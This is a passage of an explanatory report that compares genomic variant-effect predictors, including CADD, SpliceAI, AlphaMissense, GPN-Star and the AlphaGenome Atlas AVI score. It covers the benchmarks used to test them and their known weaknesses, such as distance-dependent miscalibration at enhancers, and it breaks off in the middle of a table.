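CADD estimates how harmful a variant is by comparing mutations that survived natural selection with simulated ones that never faced it. *CADD v1.7* (Schubach, Maass and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest version. The surviving group consists of about 14 million SNVs and 1.7 million indels that arose in human ancestors after they split from chimpanzees, and that nearly everyone now carries. A program generates an equal number of random mutations, with each kind occurring at roughly its natural rate. Most of these would be harmless, but selection would have removed some of them from a real population. A simple statistical model then uses more than 100 annotations, such as conservation, gene structure and chromatin measurements, to learn to tell the two groups apart.

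The AVI score relies on much the same idea, and CADD's developers already called their two groups "proxy-neutral" and "proxy-deleterious". AVI's "impactful" group consists of rare variants found in living people, so it contains almost no mutations that kill before birth, whereas CADD's simulated group includes them. But the simulation depends on assumed mutation rates, and if these are wrong for some part of the genome, the error can look like selection in CADD's scores.

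AVI's rank scale also comes from CADD, but each system ranks variants separately, so one variant might score 25 in CADD and 12 in AVI. Schubach and colleagues advise against using a single CADD cut-off to call variants harmful, and the same advice makes sense for AVI. The right cut-off depends on how severe the disease is, whether one faulty copy of the gene is enough to cause it, and how many candidates a laboratory has time to follow up.

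CADD covers about as many variants as the Atlas, with some 9 billion SNVs and more than 100 million indels, and its model takes little enough compute to rerun when an error is found. In January 2024, CADD's developers found that their new files used a randomly picked gene where several genes overlap. They rescored everything for two versions of the reference genome and posted corrected files by 20 January.

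CADD's developers also considered adding Enformer, one of AlphaGenome's predecessors, to improve the scores of non-coding variants. They decided that running it on the whole genome was not feasible and trained a small network on open chromatin instead. In some laboratory benchmarks, the small network did about as well as Enformer. Google DeepMind had the computing power to run a large model on every SNV, but this result suggests that a large model doesn't always rank variants much better than a small one. The Atlas's clearer advantage over CADD is its detail about tissues and processes. CADD users can download the annotations behind a score, but the score is one number for the whole body.

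Combining many kinds of evidence still has advantages. Schubach and colleagues compared CADD with ESM-1v, a model from Meta that scores changes to proteins. ESM-1v agreed better with laboratory measurements of protein function, but CADD was better at identifying pathogenic variants in ClinVar, which may do harm by changing a protein, by altering splicing or in some other way.

### SpliceAI and the cutting of RNA

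SpliceAI covers only splicing. Researchers at the sequencing company Illumina published it in 2019 and precomputed its scores for all SNVs within genes, along with very short indels. They trained its neural network on the RNA sequences of known human genes, with each letter labelled as the start of an intron, the end of an intron or neither.

To score a variant, the program predicts splice sites with each allele and looks for changes within 50 letters of the variant. It reports four numbers, one each for the gain and loss of an intron start and the gain and loss of an intron end. Researchers usually take the highest as the overall score. For example, a variant might lower the probability of an existing intron start from 0.95 to 0.10 and raise that of a new one, 30 letters away, from 0.01 to 0.70. The loss is 0.85 and the gain is 0.69, so the overall score is 0.85. Many laboratories use 0.2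 as a lenient threshold and 0.8 as a strict one.

The four numbers show what kind of change to expect and where, which the merged splicing score in the Atlas's download files does not. But SpliceAI makes the same prediction for every tissue, because it learned where splice sites are and not how often each tissue uses them. It also has no scores for variants outside genes, and a low score for a variant inside a gene does not rule out an effect on enhancers or transcription factors. CADD has included SpliceAI's predictions among its annotations since version 1.6, so the two scores are not independent evidence when both are high because of splicing.

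### AlphaMissense and changes to proteins

Google DeepMind published its first genome-wide catalogue of variant scores, AlphaMissense, in September 2023. It covers missense variants, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another. *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact* estimates that each person has about 8,500 missense variants, of which one or two might matter clinically. Jun Cheng was first author of both the AlphaMissense paper and the Atlas paper.

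The catalogue contains about 71 million missense SNVs, less than 1% of the number of SNVs in the Atlas. Google DeepMind also scored all 216 million possible amino acid swaps in about 19,000 human proteins, but most of these would take more than one DNA change. The codon GAG, which the sickle cell variant alters, shows why. It has nine possible SNVs:

| New codon | Result | AlphaMissense score? |
|---|---|---|
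| GTG | Valine (the sickle cell variant) | Yes |
| AAG | Lysine | Yes |
| CAG | Glutamine | Yes |
| GCG | Alanine | Yes |
| GGG | Glycine | Yes |
| GAC, GAT | Aspartic acid | Yes, the same for both |
| GAA | Glutamic acid, as before | No |
| TAG | Stop | No |

Only six of the 19 other amino acids are one DNA letter away from GAG.

AlphaMissense is a modified version of the protein structure model AlphaFold 2, and its training had two main stages. In the first, the network learned to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and from related sequences in other species. It also learned to fill in hidden amino acids in these sequences. For example, if nearly all related proteins have glutamic acid at some position, the network gives valine a low probability there, which already suggests that changing glutamic acid to valine may do damage.

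In the second stage, the team fine-tuned the network on human variants, labelling those seen in people or other primates as benign and a sample of unobserved variants as pathogenic. *AlphaMissenseR*, which presents software for working with the scores, describes these labels as "weak" because they came from population frequencies. Many unobserved variants are harmless, so the labels contain many errors, as AVI's do. The team used ClinVar only later, to calibrate the scores and choose thresholds.

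AlphaMissense classes a variant as "likely benign" if its score is below 0.34, "likely pathogenic" if it is above 0.564, and uncertain if it is in between. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* reports that 57% of all missense variants are in the benign class and 32% in the pathogenic class, which leaves 11%, or about 8 million variants, uncertain. The developers chose the thresholds to give 90% precision on ClinVar, but in a list with a smaller proportion of pathogenic variants, more of those classed as likely pathogenic will be benign.

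The same paper compared AlphaMissense with laboratory tests of 37 variants in *IRF6*, a gene involved in the development of the face. The researchers tested whether each version of the gene could make up for the loss of a zebrafish's own copy. AlphaMissense called 34 of the 37 variants pathogenic, including 15 of the 18 that worked normally in the fish. One gene is too small a sample to judge the whole catalogue, but predictions that are good on average can still be poor for individual genes.

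A variant can also damage a protein without causing disease. *Making sense of missense* gives the example of *CPA1*, a gene for a digestive enzyme. The variants linked to inflammation of the pancreas give the protein a harmful new effect, while those that only stop the enzyme from working are usually benign. AlphaMissense often classifies the second kind as pathogenic.

AlphaMissense can't predict regulatory effects because its input is a sequence of amino acids, not DNA, and that sequence doesn't include promoters, enhancers or introns. Even within an exon, two DNA changes that alter the protein in the same way get the same score. For example, changing GAG to either GAT or GAC replaces glutamate with aspartate, so the scores would be identical even if only one of the changes created a false splice site.

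Silent changes, which leave the amino acid unchanged, have no score, although some have serious consequences. Humans have two nearly identical genes, *SMN1* and *SMN2*, for a protein that nerve cells need to survive. A silent change from C to T in *SMN2* makes cells skip an exon in most of its RNA copies. *SMN2* therefore can't fully replace *SMN1*, and people who lose both copies of *SMN1* develop spinal muscular atrophy.

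Because of such cases, AVI needs both AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome's splicing predictions for coding DNA. But combining them doesn't remove AlphaMissense's errors about proteins. AlphaMissense was also trained on how often variants occur in people, which is close to what AVI was trained to predict. Unless the Atlas team corrected for this, AVI may give AlphaMissense too much weight.

AlphaMissense's terms of use are now more permissive than the Atlas's. Its predictions have a CC BY 4.0 licence, so companies may use them if they credit the source. Researchers can also browse the scores in the AlphaFold Database. *Association of genetic variants, protein domains, and phenotypes* notes that a heat map there shows every possible swap in a protein.

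### Using human variation to score non-coding DNA

AstraZeneca researchers built JARVIS for non-coding DNA, which AlphaMissense does not score. In *Prioritizing non-coding regions based on human genomic constraint and sequence context*, Vitsios, Dhindsa and colleagues (2021) deliberately left out conservation between species, a measure that can miss regulatory DNA that evolved recently.

They instead looked for parts of the genome where people have fewer common variants than expected. They moved a 3,000-letter window along 62,784 human genomes and counted all the variants in it, then only the common ones, meaning those with an allele frequency above 0.1%. In a hypothetical example, windows with 400 variants have 40 common ones on average. If one such window has only 25, selection has probably kept harmful variants there from spreading.

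This count is called gwRVIS. The DNA with the fewest common variants relative to its total number of variants was a group of non-coding sequences that are nearly the same in humans and chickens. Even protein-coding DNA had relatively more. The researchers used no data from other species, so this is good independent evidence that some non-coding DNA is under very strong selection.

JARVIS combines gwRVIS with the surrounding DNA sequence and annotations such as open chromatin. It gives each position one score, which estimates how likely a change there is to be pathogenic. It is limited by the shortage of known pathogenic variants in non-coding DNA. In ClinVar, Vitsios and colleagues found 51,230 pathogenic variants in coding DNA but only 47 in the DNA between genes and two in a set of laboratory-tested enhancers. Most of the non-coding examples were in introns, many of them presumably near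 splice sites. The wide window is another limitation, because an important ten-letter binding site has little effect on a count over 3,000 letters.

### GPN-Star and comparison between species

GPN-Star takes the opposite approach and learns only from the genomes of different species. Its developers at the University of California, Berkeley, released a preprint before publishing it in *Nature* on 9 September 2026, the day after the Atlas came out. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* (Ye, Benegas and colleagues, 2026) calls it a genomic language model because it learns by filling in missing DNA letters, much as a text model fills in missing words. It predicts each missing letter from the neighbouring letters and the matching DNA in other species, taking into account how closely the species are related.

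A variant's score compares the probabilities the model gives to the two alleles. Suppose the reference letter is an A and the model gives A a probability of 0.96, G 0.03, and C and T 0.005 each. The score for changing A to G is the natural logarithm of 0.03/0.96, or about −3.5. The score for changing A to C is about −5.3, so that change looks more harmful. Some of this difference may exist because A mutates to G more often, so the team adjusted each score using similar mutations at sites that show no sign of selection. The conservation measures in AVI, by contrast, are the same for all three SNVs at a position.

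Ye and colleagues trained three versions, on alignments of 100 vertebrates, 447 mammals and 243 primates, and released each version's scores for every human SNV. The vertebrate version did best on missense variants, and the mammal version did best on non-coding variants that cause disease. The primate version was best at finding variants that contribute to common traits such as height, probably because much of the regulatory DNA that affects these traits evolved recently.

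GPN-Star outperformed AlphaGenome's own scores on known non-coding disease variants, so a model can identify harmful changes without predicting what they do in a cell. But GPN-Star makes no predictions about particular tissues, and Ye and colleagues write that laboratory data on gene activity remain essential for studying them. GPN-Star also handles indels poorly because it depends on a fixed alignment, and, like AVI, it may underrate variants that cause disease only in old age.

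### How researchers look up several scores at once

Few laboratories query these catalogues one by one. Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor, the source of AVI's protein flags, can also add scores from CADD, SpliceAI and AlphaMissense to a whole list of variants. The dbNSFP database collects dozens of scores for variants that alter proteins, so researchers can download them together. In *AnnotateMissense*, Muneeb and Ascher (2026) took 90.6 million missense variants from dbNSFP version 5.1. AlphaMissense has fewer, 71 million, probably because dbNSFP includes more alternative versions of each protein.

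Agreement among many scores can look like stronger evidence than it is. Muneeb and Ascher combined 303 pieces of information to classify missense variants in ClinVar and scored 0.941 on a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Leaving out AlphaMissense and the ESM models made almost no difference, because other inputs contained much the same information. Leaving out earlier prediction tools and population frequencies lowered the score to 0.758. Some of the earlier tools had been trained on ClinVar or similar databases, so the 0.941 may be partly circular.

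| Resource | Variants covered | Coding or non-coding | Cell-type detail | Mechanism shown | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADD | All SNVs; over 100 million indels | Both | None | Underlying annotations, but not their share of the score | 1.7 (2024) |
| SpliceAI | SNVs and very short indels within genes | Both | None | Gain or loss of a splice site, and its position | 2019 model |
| AlphaMissense | About 71 million missense SNVs | Coding | None | None beyond the amino acid swap | 2023 release |
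| JARVIS | Positions in non-coding DNA | Non-coding | None | None | 2021 release |
| GPN-Star | All SNVs | Both | None | None | Vertebrate, mammal and primate models (2026) |
| AlphaGenome Atlas | All SNVs; over 100 million indels | Both | Hundreds of cell types and tissues | Predicted changes in gene expression, splicing, chromatin and other processes | September 2026 release, from the first AlphaGenome |

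### Measuring effects instead of predicting them

The Atlas of Variant Effects Alliance has a similar name and goal, but it collects laboratory measurements. By 2023 it had more than 400 members in 30 countries. Its members and other laboratories use multiplexed assays. In a typical assay, researchers make every possible change in a gene, put the altered versions into cells, and let the cells grow. They then sequence the DNA to see which versions have become rarer. If a version nearly disappears, the change probably damaged something the cells needed.

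*An Atlas of Variant Effects to understand the genome at nucleotide resolution* counted about 11 million measured variants in 2023. Even if each were a different human SNV, they would make up about 0.1% of the 9 billion in AlphaGenome Atlas. The measured variants covered less than 1% of the part of the genome known to matter clinically, and no gene or regulatory element had measurements across a wide range of cell types.

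A measurement is usually better evidence than a prediction, but each assay detects only some effects. For example, an assay that uses a copy of a gene without its introns can't detect most splicing effects, so researchers may need several assays to understand a single gene.

The alliance expects its maps to improve computer predictions, just as decades of laboratory work on protein structures made AlphaFold possible. The maps are already used to test predictions, and both Schubach's and Ye's teams checked their scores against measurements from 31 sets of protein variants. AlphaGenome was trained almost entirely on data from genetically unmodified cells, so maps of edited regulatory DNA can test its predictions on a kind of data that was rare in its training.

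## How well the AVI score picks out disease-causing variants

Google DeepMind says the AVI score has "best-in-class performance" on many benchmarks for pathogenic variants and rare disease. The Atlas team compared it with other scores on variants that specialists had already classified, laboratory screens of edited cells, and patients with a known genetic diagnosis. AVI did best in most of these comparisons, but its lead depends heavily on the kind of variant and on which tools it is compared with.

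### Measuring a ranking with AUPRC

The main results use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high only when the disease-causing variants are near the very top of a list. Suppose a patient has 1,000 candidate variants, one of which causes the illness, and a researcher reads down the list from the highest score. At each point, precision is the share of variants read so far that cause disease, and recall is the share of disease-causing variants found so far. If the disease-causing variant is fourth, recall rises from 0 to 100% when the researcher reaches it, and precision at that point is 1/4. With only one disease-causing variant, the AUPRC equals that precision, 0.25.

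An older measure, AUROC, is the probability that a true variant outranks a randomly chosen harmless one. It barely changes over the part of the list that matters most:

| Place of the true variant among 1,000 | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 4th | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| 50th | 0.02 | 0.951 |

An AUROC of 0.951 sounds excellent, but here it means that 49 harmless variants come before the true one.

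When a list contains several pathogenic variants, the AUPRC averages the precision at each of them. If there are two, ranked first and fourth, the AUPRC is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. Randomly ranking a long list gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the proportion of pathogenic variants in it. An AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than guessing if half the variants are pathogenic, but far better than guessing if only one in 100 is.

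### ClinVar results by class of variant

An Atlas guide on the website Agentpedia lists the results Google DeepMind reported for five classes of SNV in ClinVar. The task in each class was to rank pathogenic variants above benign ones.

| Class | Where the variant lies or what it does | AVI | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-altering | Changes the amino acid sequence | 0.90 | 0.86 (GPN-Star, vertebrate version) |
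| Intronic | In a section that the cell cuts out of the RNA | 0.76 | 0.44 (GPN-Star, vertebrate version) |
| Synonymous | In a codon, but leaves the amino acid the same | 0.57 | 0.35 (CADD 1.7) |
| 3′ UTR | In the RNA after the stop codon | 0.50 | 0.18 (GPN-Star, mammal version) |
| 5′ UTR | In the RNA before the start codon | 0.26 | 0.27 (GPN-Star, vertebrate version) |

UTR stands for untranslated region. The cell keeps these two ends of the RNA after splicing but doesn't translate them into protein.

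The guide doesn't give the number of variants in each class or the share that were pathogenic, so scores can be safely compared only within a row. AVI's 0.26 for the 5′ UTR could mean that it ranks these variants badly, or just that few of them were pathogenic. The 0.01 gap in that row is so small that another sample of variants might reverse it.

All five classes lie within genes. ClinVar has very few pathogenic variants in enhancers or in the DNA between genes, so these results hardly test AVI on the distant regulatory DNA that makes up much of the Atlas.

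### Why the lead is largest outside protein-altering variants

Rival tools already ranked protein-altering variants well. AlphaMissense and conservation provide most of the useful information about these variants, so AlphaGenome's predictions added little.

AlphaMissense doesn't score synonymous variants, and most of the known harmful ones cause harm by altering splicing. CADD, the best alternative to AVI for this class, uses SpliceAI's predictions, but AVI weights its evidence separately for each variant, so it can give splicing more influence when the other evidence supports it.

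Introns are difficult for tools that compare species. A variant can create a false splice site deep in an intron, at a position where the original letter did nothing. Other mammals may have any letter at that position, so it looks unimportant.

Harmful variants in the 3′ UTR often affect the polyadenylation signal, which marks where the cell should end the RNA copy. Some people with beta-thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia, have a single-letter change in this signal in the beta-globin gene. The cell then cuts the RNA in the wrong place and makes too little beta-globin. AVI has one input for polyadenylation and another for the amount of RNA, and both could reflect a change like this.

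AVI's poor result in the 5′ UTR probably has a partly different cause. A variant there can create an extra start codon ahead of the normal one, so the cell begins translating in the wrong place. One such variant in the gene *CDKN2A* raises the risk of melanoma. These variants may hardly change the amount of RNA, and none of AlphaGenome's 11 modalities measures translation. AVI's start codon flag covers only the loss of the normal start codon. The small number of known pathogenic variants may also contribute to the poor result.

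### An outside test on introns

The AVI score's lead on intronic variants in the ClinVar comparison, 0.76 to 0.44, is hard to interpret because none of the best competing methods is a specialised splicing tool. In an earlier ClinVar test of splicing, AlphaGenome beat Pangolin, a specialised tool, by only 0.02.

Shitik, Zolotikov and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity*. They collected 36 pathogenic variants from patients with inherited retinal diseases, all more than 50 letters from the nearest exon, and 103 benign intronic variants. A random ranking of this set would have an AUPRC of 36/139, or 0.26.

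AlphaGenome's merged splicing score and SpliceAI both reached 0.88, and Pangolin reached 0.89. The researchers found no significant difference in AUROC among the three. CADD scored 0.54. GPN-Star scored 0.33, only a little better than chance.

Researchers outside Google DeepMind also found a large gap between AlphaGenome and GPN-Star. But two older splicing tools have the same lead over GPN-Star, so much of AVI's lead on intronic variants probably comes from including splicing at all. A laboratory that already runs SpliceAI would probably see a smaller improvement than the ClinVar figures suggest. AVI would still give it a single scale for comparing splicing variants with missense and other variants.

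Splicing predictions also miss some intronic variants completely. SpliceAI gave three of the ten experimentally confirmed variants a score of 0.01 or less, and Shitik and colleagues think these three act in some way other than by creating a splice site. AVI's inputs for chromatin and gene expression might help with such cases, but the study tested AlphaGenome's splicing score, not AVI. No comparable outside test of AVI seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

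### The circularity objection

Switzerland Omics warns that ClinVar labels and variant scores share evidence, and the 2015 clinical standards help explain why. Under those standards, an allele frequency above 5% is normally enough on its own to classify a variant as benign. A new stop codon counts as very strong evidence of harm if losing the gene's function is a known cause of the disease. Agreement among computer predictions adds some weight, and many of those predictions use conservation.

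Suppose specialists are unsure about 100 variants and use conservation to decide how to label each one. A score based on conservation will agree with nearly all 100 labels, even if 30 of them are wrong.

AVI was trained on allele frequencies, so it could not simply learn specialists' past decisions. This removes the most direct form of circularity, but AVI still uses conservation and a flag for new stop codons, which overlap with the evidence specialists used to label the variants.

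Frequency creates another overlap, because AVI learned to give low scores to the kinds of variants that become common, and specialists classify common variants as benign. If many benign variants in the test are common, AVI's result partly reflects a distinction that researchers could make by looking up the frequency. In a patient's genome, researchers usually discard the common variants first, so the score then has to separate rare harmful variants from rare harmless ones, which is harder. A stricter test would compare pathogenic variants only with benign variants that are equally rare.

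The comparison with other models may also favor AVI. GPN-Star was trained only on differences between species, so it benefits less than AVI when specialists have labeled variants benign based on how common they are in people.

Shitik and colleagues' benchmark has some of the same weaknesses. ClinVar supplied the labels for 26 of the 36 pathogenic variants, and every benign variant has an allele frequency above 1%. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only the ten pathogenic variants that experiments had confirmed, the tools ranked in the same order. With so few variants, the order could be partly luck, but it suggests that circular labels don't explain the splicing tools' success.

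### Saturation genome editing

Laboratory screens do not rely on clinical judgement. In saturation genome editing, a multiplexed assay, researchers use CRISPR to edit part of a gene that cells need to grow. The gene stays in its normal place in the chromosome, with its introns intact, so the screen can detect damage to splicing as well as to the protein.

The researchers sequence the cells a few days after editing and again a week or more later. Suppose 0.08% of the gene copies carry a certain change at first and 0.01% carry it later. The change scores log₂(0.01/0.08) = −3, which means most of the cells with it died or stopped dividing. A harmless change keeps its share of the population and scores about 0.

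The Atlas team compared AVI with the measured effects using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree in order. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If four variants rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in an experiment and 1, 3, 2, 4 by score, the correlation is 0.8. Spearman correlation suits AVI because an AVI score is itself a rank and isn't expected to match growth rates in absolute terms.

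The team tested AVI on ten screens that it had kept out of AVI's development. AVI had the highest correlation of all the scores in eight of them, according to Switzerland Omics. This is the best answer so far to the circularity objection, because whether cells in a dish grow or die doesn't depend on what specialists think of a variant, and AVI never trained on growth measurements. The result doesn't show how large the margins were or how close AVI came to the correct order in any one screen.

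The screens also leave out most of the genome. Laboratories tend to edit exons and the few letters on either side of them, where most changes affect the protein or an existing splice site. The screens therefore provide little or no test of AVI's inputs for distant enhancers. Cell growth is also a narrow measure of harm, since a variant that prevents a neuron from firing may not affect the fast-growing cells that laboratories use.

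Switzerland Omics would like Google DeepMind and its partners to select variants of uncertain significance in advance, predict their effects, and then measure those effects in suitable cells. Specialists have not yet settled whether these variants are benign or disease-causing, so a score couldn't succeed by matching existing labels.

### Finding the known cause in a patient's genome

The GREGoR Consortium (Genomics Research to Elucidate the Genetics of Rare Diseases) is a group of American research centres funded by the National Institutes of Health. It studies families whose illness standard genetic testing has not explained. Its solved cases allow a more realistic test, in which researchers can rank a patient's variants as if the diagnosis were still unknown, then check where the real cause comes in the list.

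Cheng and colleagues reportedly found that AVI ranked the causal variant in the top 50 in 29.5% of these cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD. If each patient had 10,000 candidate variants, a random order would put the causal one in the top 50 in 0.5% of cases.

It may seem odd that a score with an AUPRC of 0.76 or 0.90 on ClinVar should miss the top 50 in most patients. The difference comes largely from the number of harmless variants. Suppose that some cut-off catches 80% of pathogenic variants and 1% of harmless ones:

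| | Pathogenic | Harmless | Pathogenic above the cut-off | Harmless above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 100 | 900 | 80 | 9 |
| One patient | 1 | 9,999 | 0 or 1 | About 100 |

The score distinguishes pathogenic variants from harmless ones equally well in the benchmark and in the patient. But 90% of the benchmark variants above the cut-off are pathogenic, while the variant causing the patient's disease is at best one of about 101 above the cut-off and can easily rank outside the top 50.

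Some of the variants that AVI ranks above the disease-causing one may really be damaging. A healthy person has around 100 variants that probably disable one copy of a gene, and many of these genes can lose a copy without affecting health. AVI can therefore correctly give a high score to a variant that destroys a protein but is unrelated to the illness. The causes of recessive diseases are even harder to pick out, because AVI's training labels are least reliable for these diseases.

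For the other 70% of patients, a researcher who read only the top 50 variants would miss the diagnosis. The score can still help these patients, because few researchers would use it alone. Suppose the causal variant ranks 400th, and only 5% of the variants above it are in genes that could explain the symptoms. Restricting the list to those genes would move the causal variant up to about 21st. DNA from the parents can shorten the list further, for example by showing which variants are new in the child. But restricting the list to known genes will exclude the causal variant if nobody has yet linked its gene to the disease.

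Results from solved cases may not carry over to unsolved ones. Researchers often use older scores such as CADD to find the cause, so solved cases probably include too many variants that CADD ranks highly. This bias would favor CADD, making AVI's lead more impressive. But unsolved cases are likely to be harder for every tool. In some of them, the cause is a long deletion, a repeated stretch of DNA or another change that the Atlas doesn't cover, so the ranked list won't include it.

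Reading further down a ranking finds more disease-causing variants but soon adds many more candidates to examine. Shitik and colleagues tested this with SpliceAI on 214 eye-disease genes in 50 genomes. At the usual lenient cut-off of 0.2, there were an average of eight rare candidates per genome to examine, and SpliceAI detected 24 of the 35 pathogenic variants it could score. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 let it detect 28 but left 85 candidates per genome.

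## Where the molecular predictions are reliable and where they fail

Good test results for AVI don't show that the molecular predictions are accurate. Researchers need those predictions to know which gene a variant affects, in which tissue and by how much.

At the launch, Žiga Avsec told reporters that these predictions work well for variants that affect splicing or promoters but can miss others, particularly those in enhancers. According to Kahn, Avsec also rated the predictions less accurate overall than AlphaFold's protein structures. The Atlas paper adds that the training data have gaps and that the model struggles to predict the indirect effects of a variant that alters how much of a regulatory protein a cell makes.

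Several outside groups have compared AlphaGenome with laboratory measurements, and their results broadly agree with Avsec's account. They ran the model themselves instead of looking up Atlas scores, so their scores may differ slightly from those in the Atlas.

### Splicing and promoters

A model like AlphaGenome is well suited to predicting splicing because most of the signals that mark a splice site lie close to it, and the human genome has roughly 200,000 exons to learn from.

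*BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for DNA models, uses laboratory measurements of how far 590,104 mutations in 466 genes change the share of RNA copies that include a certain exon. The Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects, calculated within each gene and then averaged over the genes, was 0.62 for AlphaGenome and 0.67 for SpliceAI. Repeat measurements agreed with each other at 0.81. AlphaGenome's ranking of mutations is clearly useful, but SpliceAI, a specialised model from 2019, is still slightly better, and with this many genes the gap is unlikely to be chance.

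Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, tested promoter predictions by editing cells. The gene *RHD* makes the molecule that is present on red blood cells in "positive" blood groups and absent in "negative" ones. The researchers searched for non-coding changes that would lower the gene's activity, then made two of them in K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line that uses *RHD*. The two changes are 12 letters apart, near where transcription starts. AlphaGenome predicted a large fall in RNA for one change and a small one for the other. Both edits lowered the amount of RNA, and the one with the larger predicted effect also caused the clearer drop in the molecule on the cell surface.

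This was a direct test, because the researchers changed the DNA in its natural place and followed the effect through to the protein. But it compared only two variants, and a random guess would put two variants in the right order half the time. The editing enzyme also changed some neighbouring letters, so the larger drop may not be due to a single variant. The paper is also inconsistent about the weaker edit. Its results section describes a marked fall in RNA for both edits, but its discussion section reports no meaningful change at sites with low predicted impact.

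### Predicted effects shrink with distance

Larger tests of promoters and enhancers use reporter assays. Researchers make versions of a regulatory element with single-letter changes, put each version next to a "reporter" gene in living cells, and measure how much RNA the gene produces.

*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a preprint from July, compares AlphaGenome with reporter measurements of 20,549 SNVs in 15 promoters and enhancers. For each element, the author divided the spread of the predicted effects on the target gene's RNA by the spread of the measured effects. The ratio should be 1, or at least similar everywhere. Instead it ranged from 5.79 to 0.03, as these six elements show:

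| Target gene | Distance from gene start (letters) | Measured spread | Predicted spread | Ratio | Correlation within the element |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 0.119 | 0.687 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 0.252 | 0.300 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *FOXE1* | 328 | 0.074 | 0.133 | 1.80 | −0.02 |
| *IRF6* | 9,947 | 0.148 | 0.060 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| *BCL11A* | 58,414 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.237 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

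The median ratio was 2.26 for the eight elements within 500 letters of a gene's start and 0.10 for the five more than 10,000 letters away. By the standard of this assay, AlphaGenome's predicted effects are therefore too widely spread near promoters and too small at distant enhancers.

This causes trouble for anyone who applies one cut-off to the whole genome. Suppose a researcher keeps every variant with an expression score above 0.1 or below −0.1. In the *HBB* promoter, where the typical spread is 0.687, most variants pass. In the *SORT1* enhancer, even a variant with ten times the typical effect could be excluded, because it would score only 0.08. Pooling all the variants and ranking them by the size of the predicted effect gave an AUROC of about 0.56 for finding those with a significant measured effect, where 0.5 is chance. Google DeepMind has not recommended a cut-off. A member of its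 team told users in September 2025 that the right calibration might differ between kinds of variants and predictions.

To see where the shrinkage comes from, the author also scored 4,800 control variants at various distances from 12 genes. The spread of the predicted effects on RNA fell about 25-fold between the promoter and a distance of 100,000 letters. For open chromatin, it fell only about twofold. The fall in RNA effects roughly followed a power law:

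spread ∝ distance^(−k)

The exponent k, which describes how quickly the typical predicted effect shrinks with distance from the gene, varied between genes from 0.27 to 0.62. If k is 0.5, a variant 100 times further from the gene has a tenth of the typical predicted effect.

A change in open chromatin happens at the variant, so AlphaGenome can predict it from the letters nearby. To predict a change in RNA, the model also has to link the enhancer to the right gene and estimate how much that gene depends on it. It probably had too few examples to learn this well, since each gene occurs only once in the reference genome. A model can also predict much of a gene's activity from the DNA around its promoter alone.

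Some of the shrinkage may be correct. A reporter assay places every enhancer right beside the gene, so distance can't weaken the measured effect. On a real chromosome, a distant enhancer often shares control of its gene with several others, and one changed letter may make little difference. But this can't explain all of the shrinkage, because earlier genetic research found that a common single-letter change in the *SORT1* enhancer raises the gene's activity several-fold in the human liver.

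The correlations in the last column are stronger evidence that the predictions are weak in enhancers, because they depend only on how the variants within each element are ranked. Among the 15 elements, the median correlation was about 0.4 for elements within 500 letters of a gene's start and 0.13 for elements more than 10,000 letters away. Rescaling the scores can't correct a wrong ranking, which may be why adjusting them separately for each element raised the pooled AUROC only from 0.56 to 0.59. With 15 elements, that gain could easily be chance.

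The author's method may have made the model look worse on enhancers than it is. For each variant, the author took the largest change across about 400 RNA tracks instead of the change in the track closest to the cells in the assay, and enhancers differ more between cell types than promoters do. Editing distant enhancers in their natural place in the genome would be a fairer test. Murphy, Nagai and Koo (2026) write in *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* that rigorous evaluation on data of this kind is still missing.

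Close to a gene, the predictions can be good enough to save a laboratory a lot of work. The C228T change in the *TERT* promoter is the most frequent non-coding driver mutation in human cancer, and it had the largest measured effect of the 777 variants tested in that promoter. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that it increases the gene's activity and ranked it 14th. A laboratory that tested the model's top 20 candidates would therefore have found the mutation, although the ranking has been presented as a failure.

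### Whether quantile scores or AVI correct the problem

Quantile scores don't correct for a variant's distance from a gene, because they rank every variant on a track against the same set of common variants. A promoter variant with a larger raw score than an enhancer variant on the same track therefore has an equal or higher quantile. Correcting for distance would require separate comparison groups, such as one for variants within 1,000 letters of a gene and another for variants beyond 10,000. The calibration study tested only raw scores, and Google DeepMind had recalibrated the quantiles a month earlier, so how well the quantiles perform on this task is unknown.

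AVI has a better chance of compensating for distance. Distance isn't among its 18 inputs, but the small network that sets its weights could partly infer it from them. A variant that changes the predicted start of transcription probably lies in a promoter, so the network could give less weight to the predicted change in RNA. For a variant in a distant enhancer, the chromatin inputs keep most of their size and the conservation inputs don't depend on distance. AVI could therefore rank the variant highly even if the predicted change in RNA is tiny. Nobody seems to have tested this, and ClinVar has too few pathogenic enhancer variants to show whether it happens.

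Even if AVI ranks such variants well, it can't restore the size of their molecular effects, because it learned from variants' rarity. In *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that a variant's rarity had little connection with its effect in a reporter assay. The effect was significant for 2.3% of randomly chosen variants recorded only once in gnomAD and for 2.1% of variants with an allele frequency above 5%.

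### A large test in neurons

Salomon and colleagues ran their assay in human neurons grown from stem cells. They tested variants in regulatory elements within 50,000 letters of the starts of more than 500 genes, most of them linked to disease. Of the 38,968 variants successfully tested, 1,018 (2.6%) significantly changed the activity of their element. They then checked how well several models could pick out those 1,018 variants. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.026.

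| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
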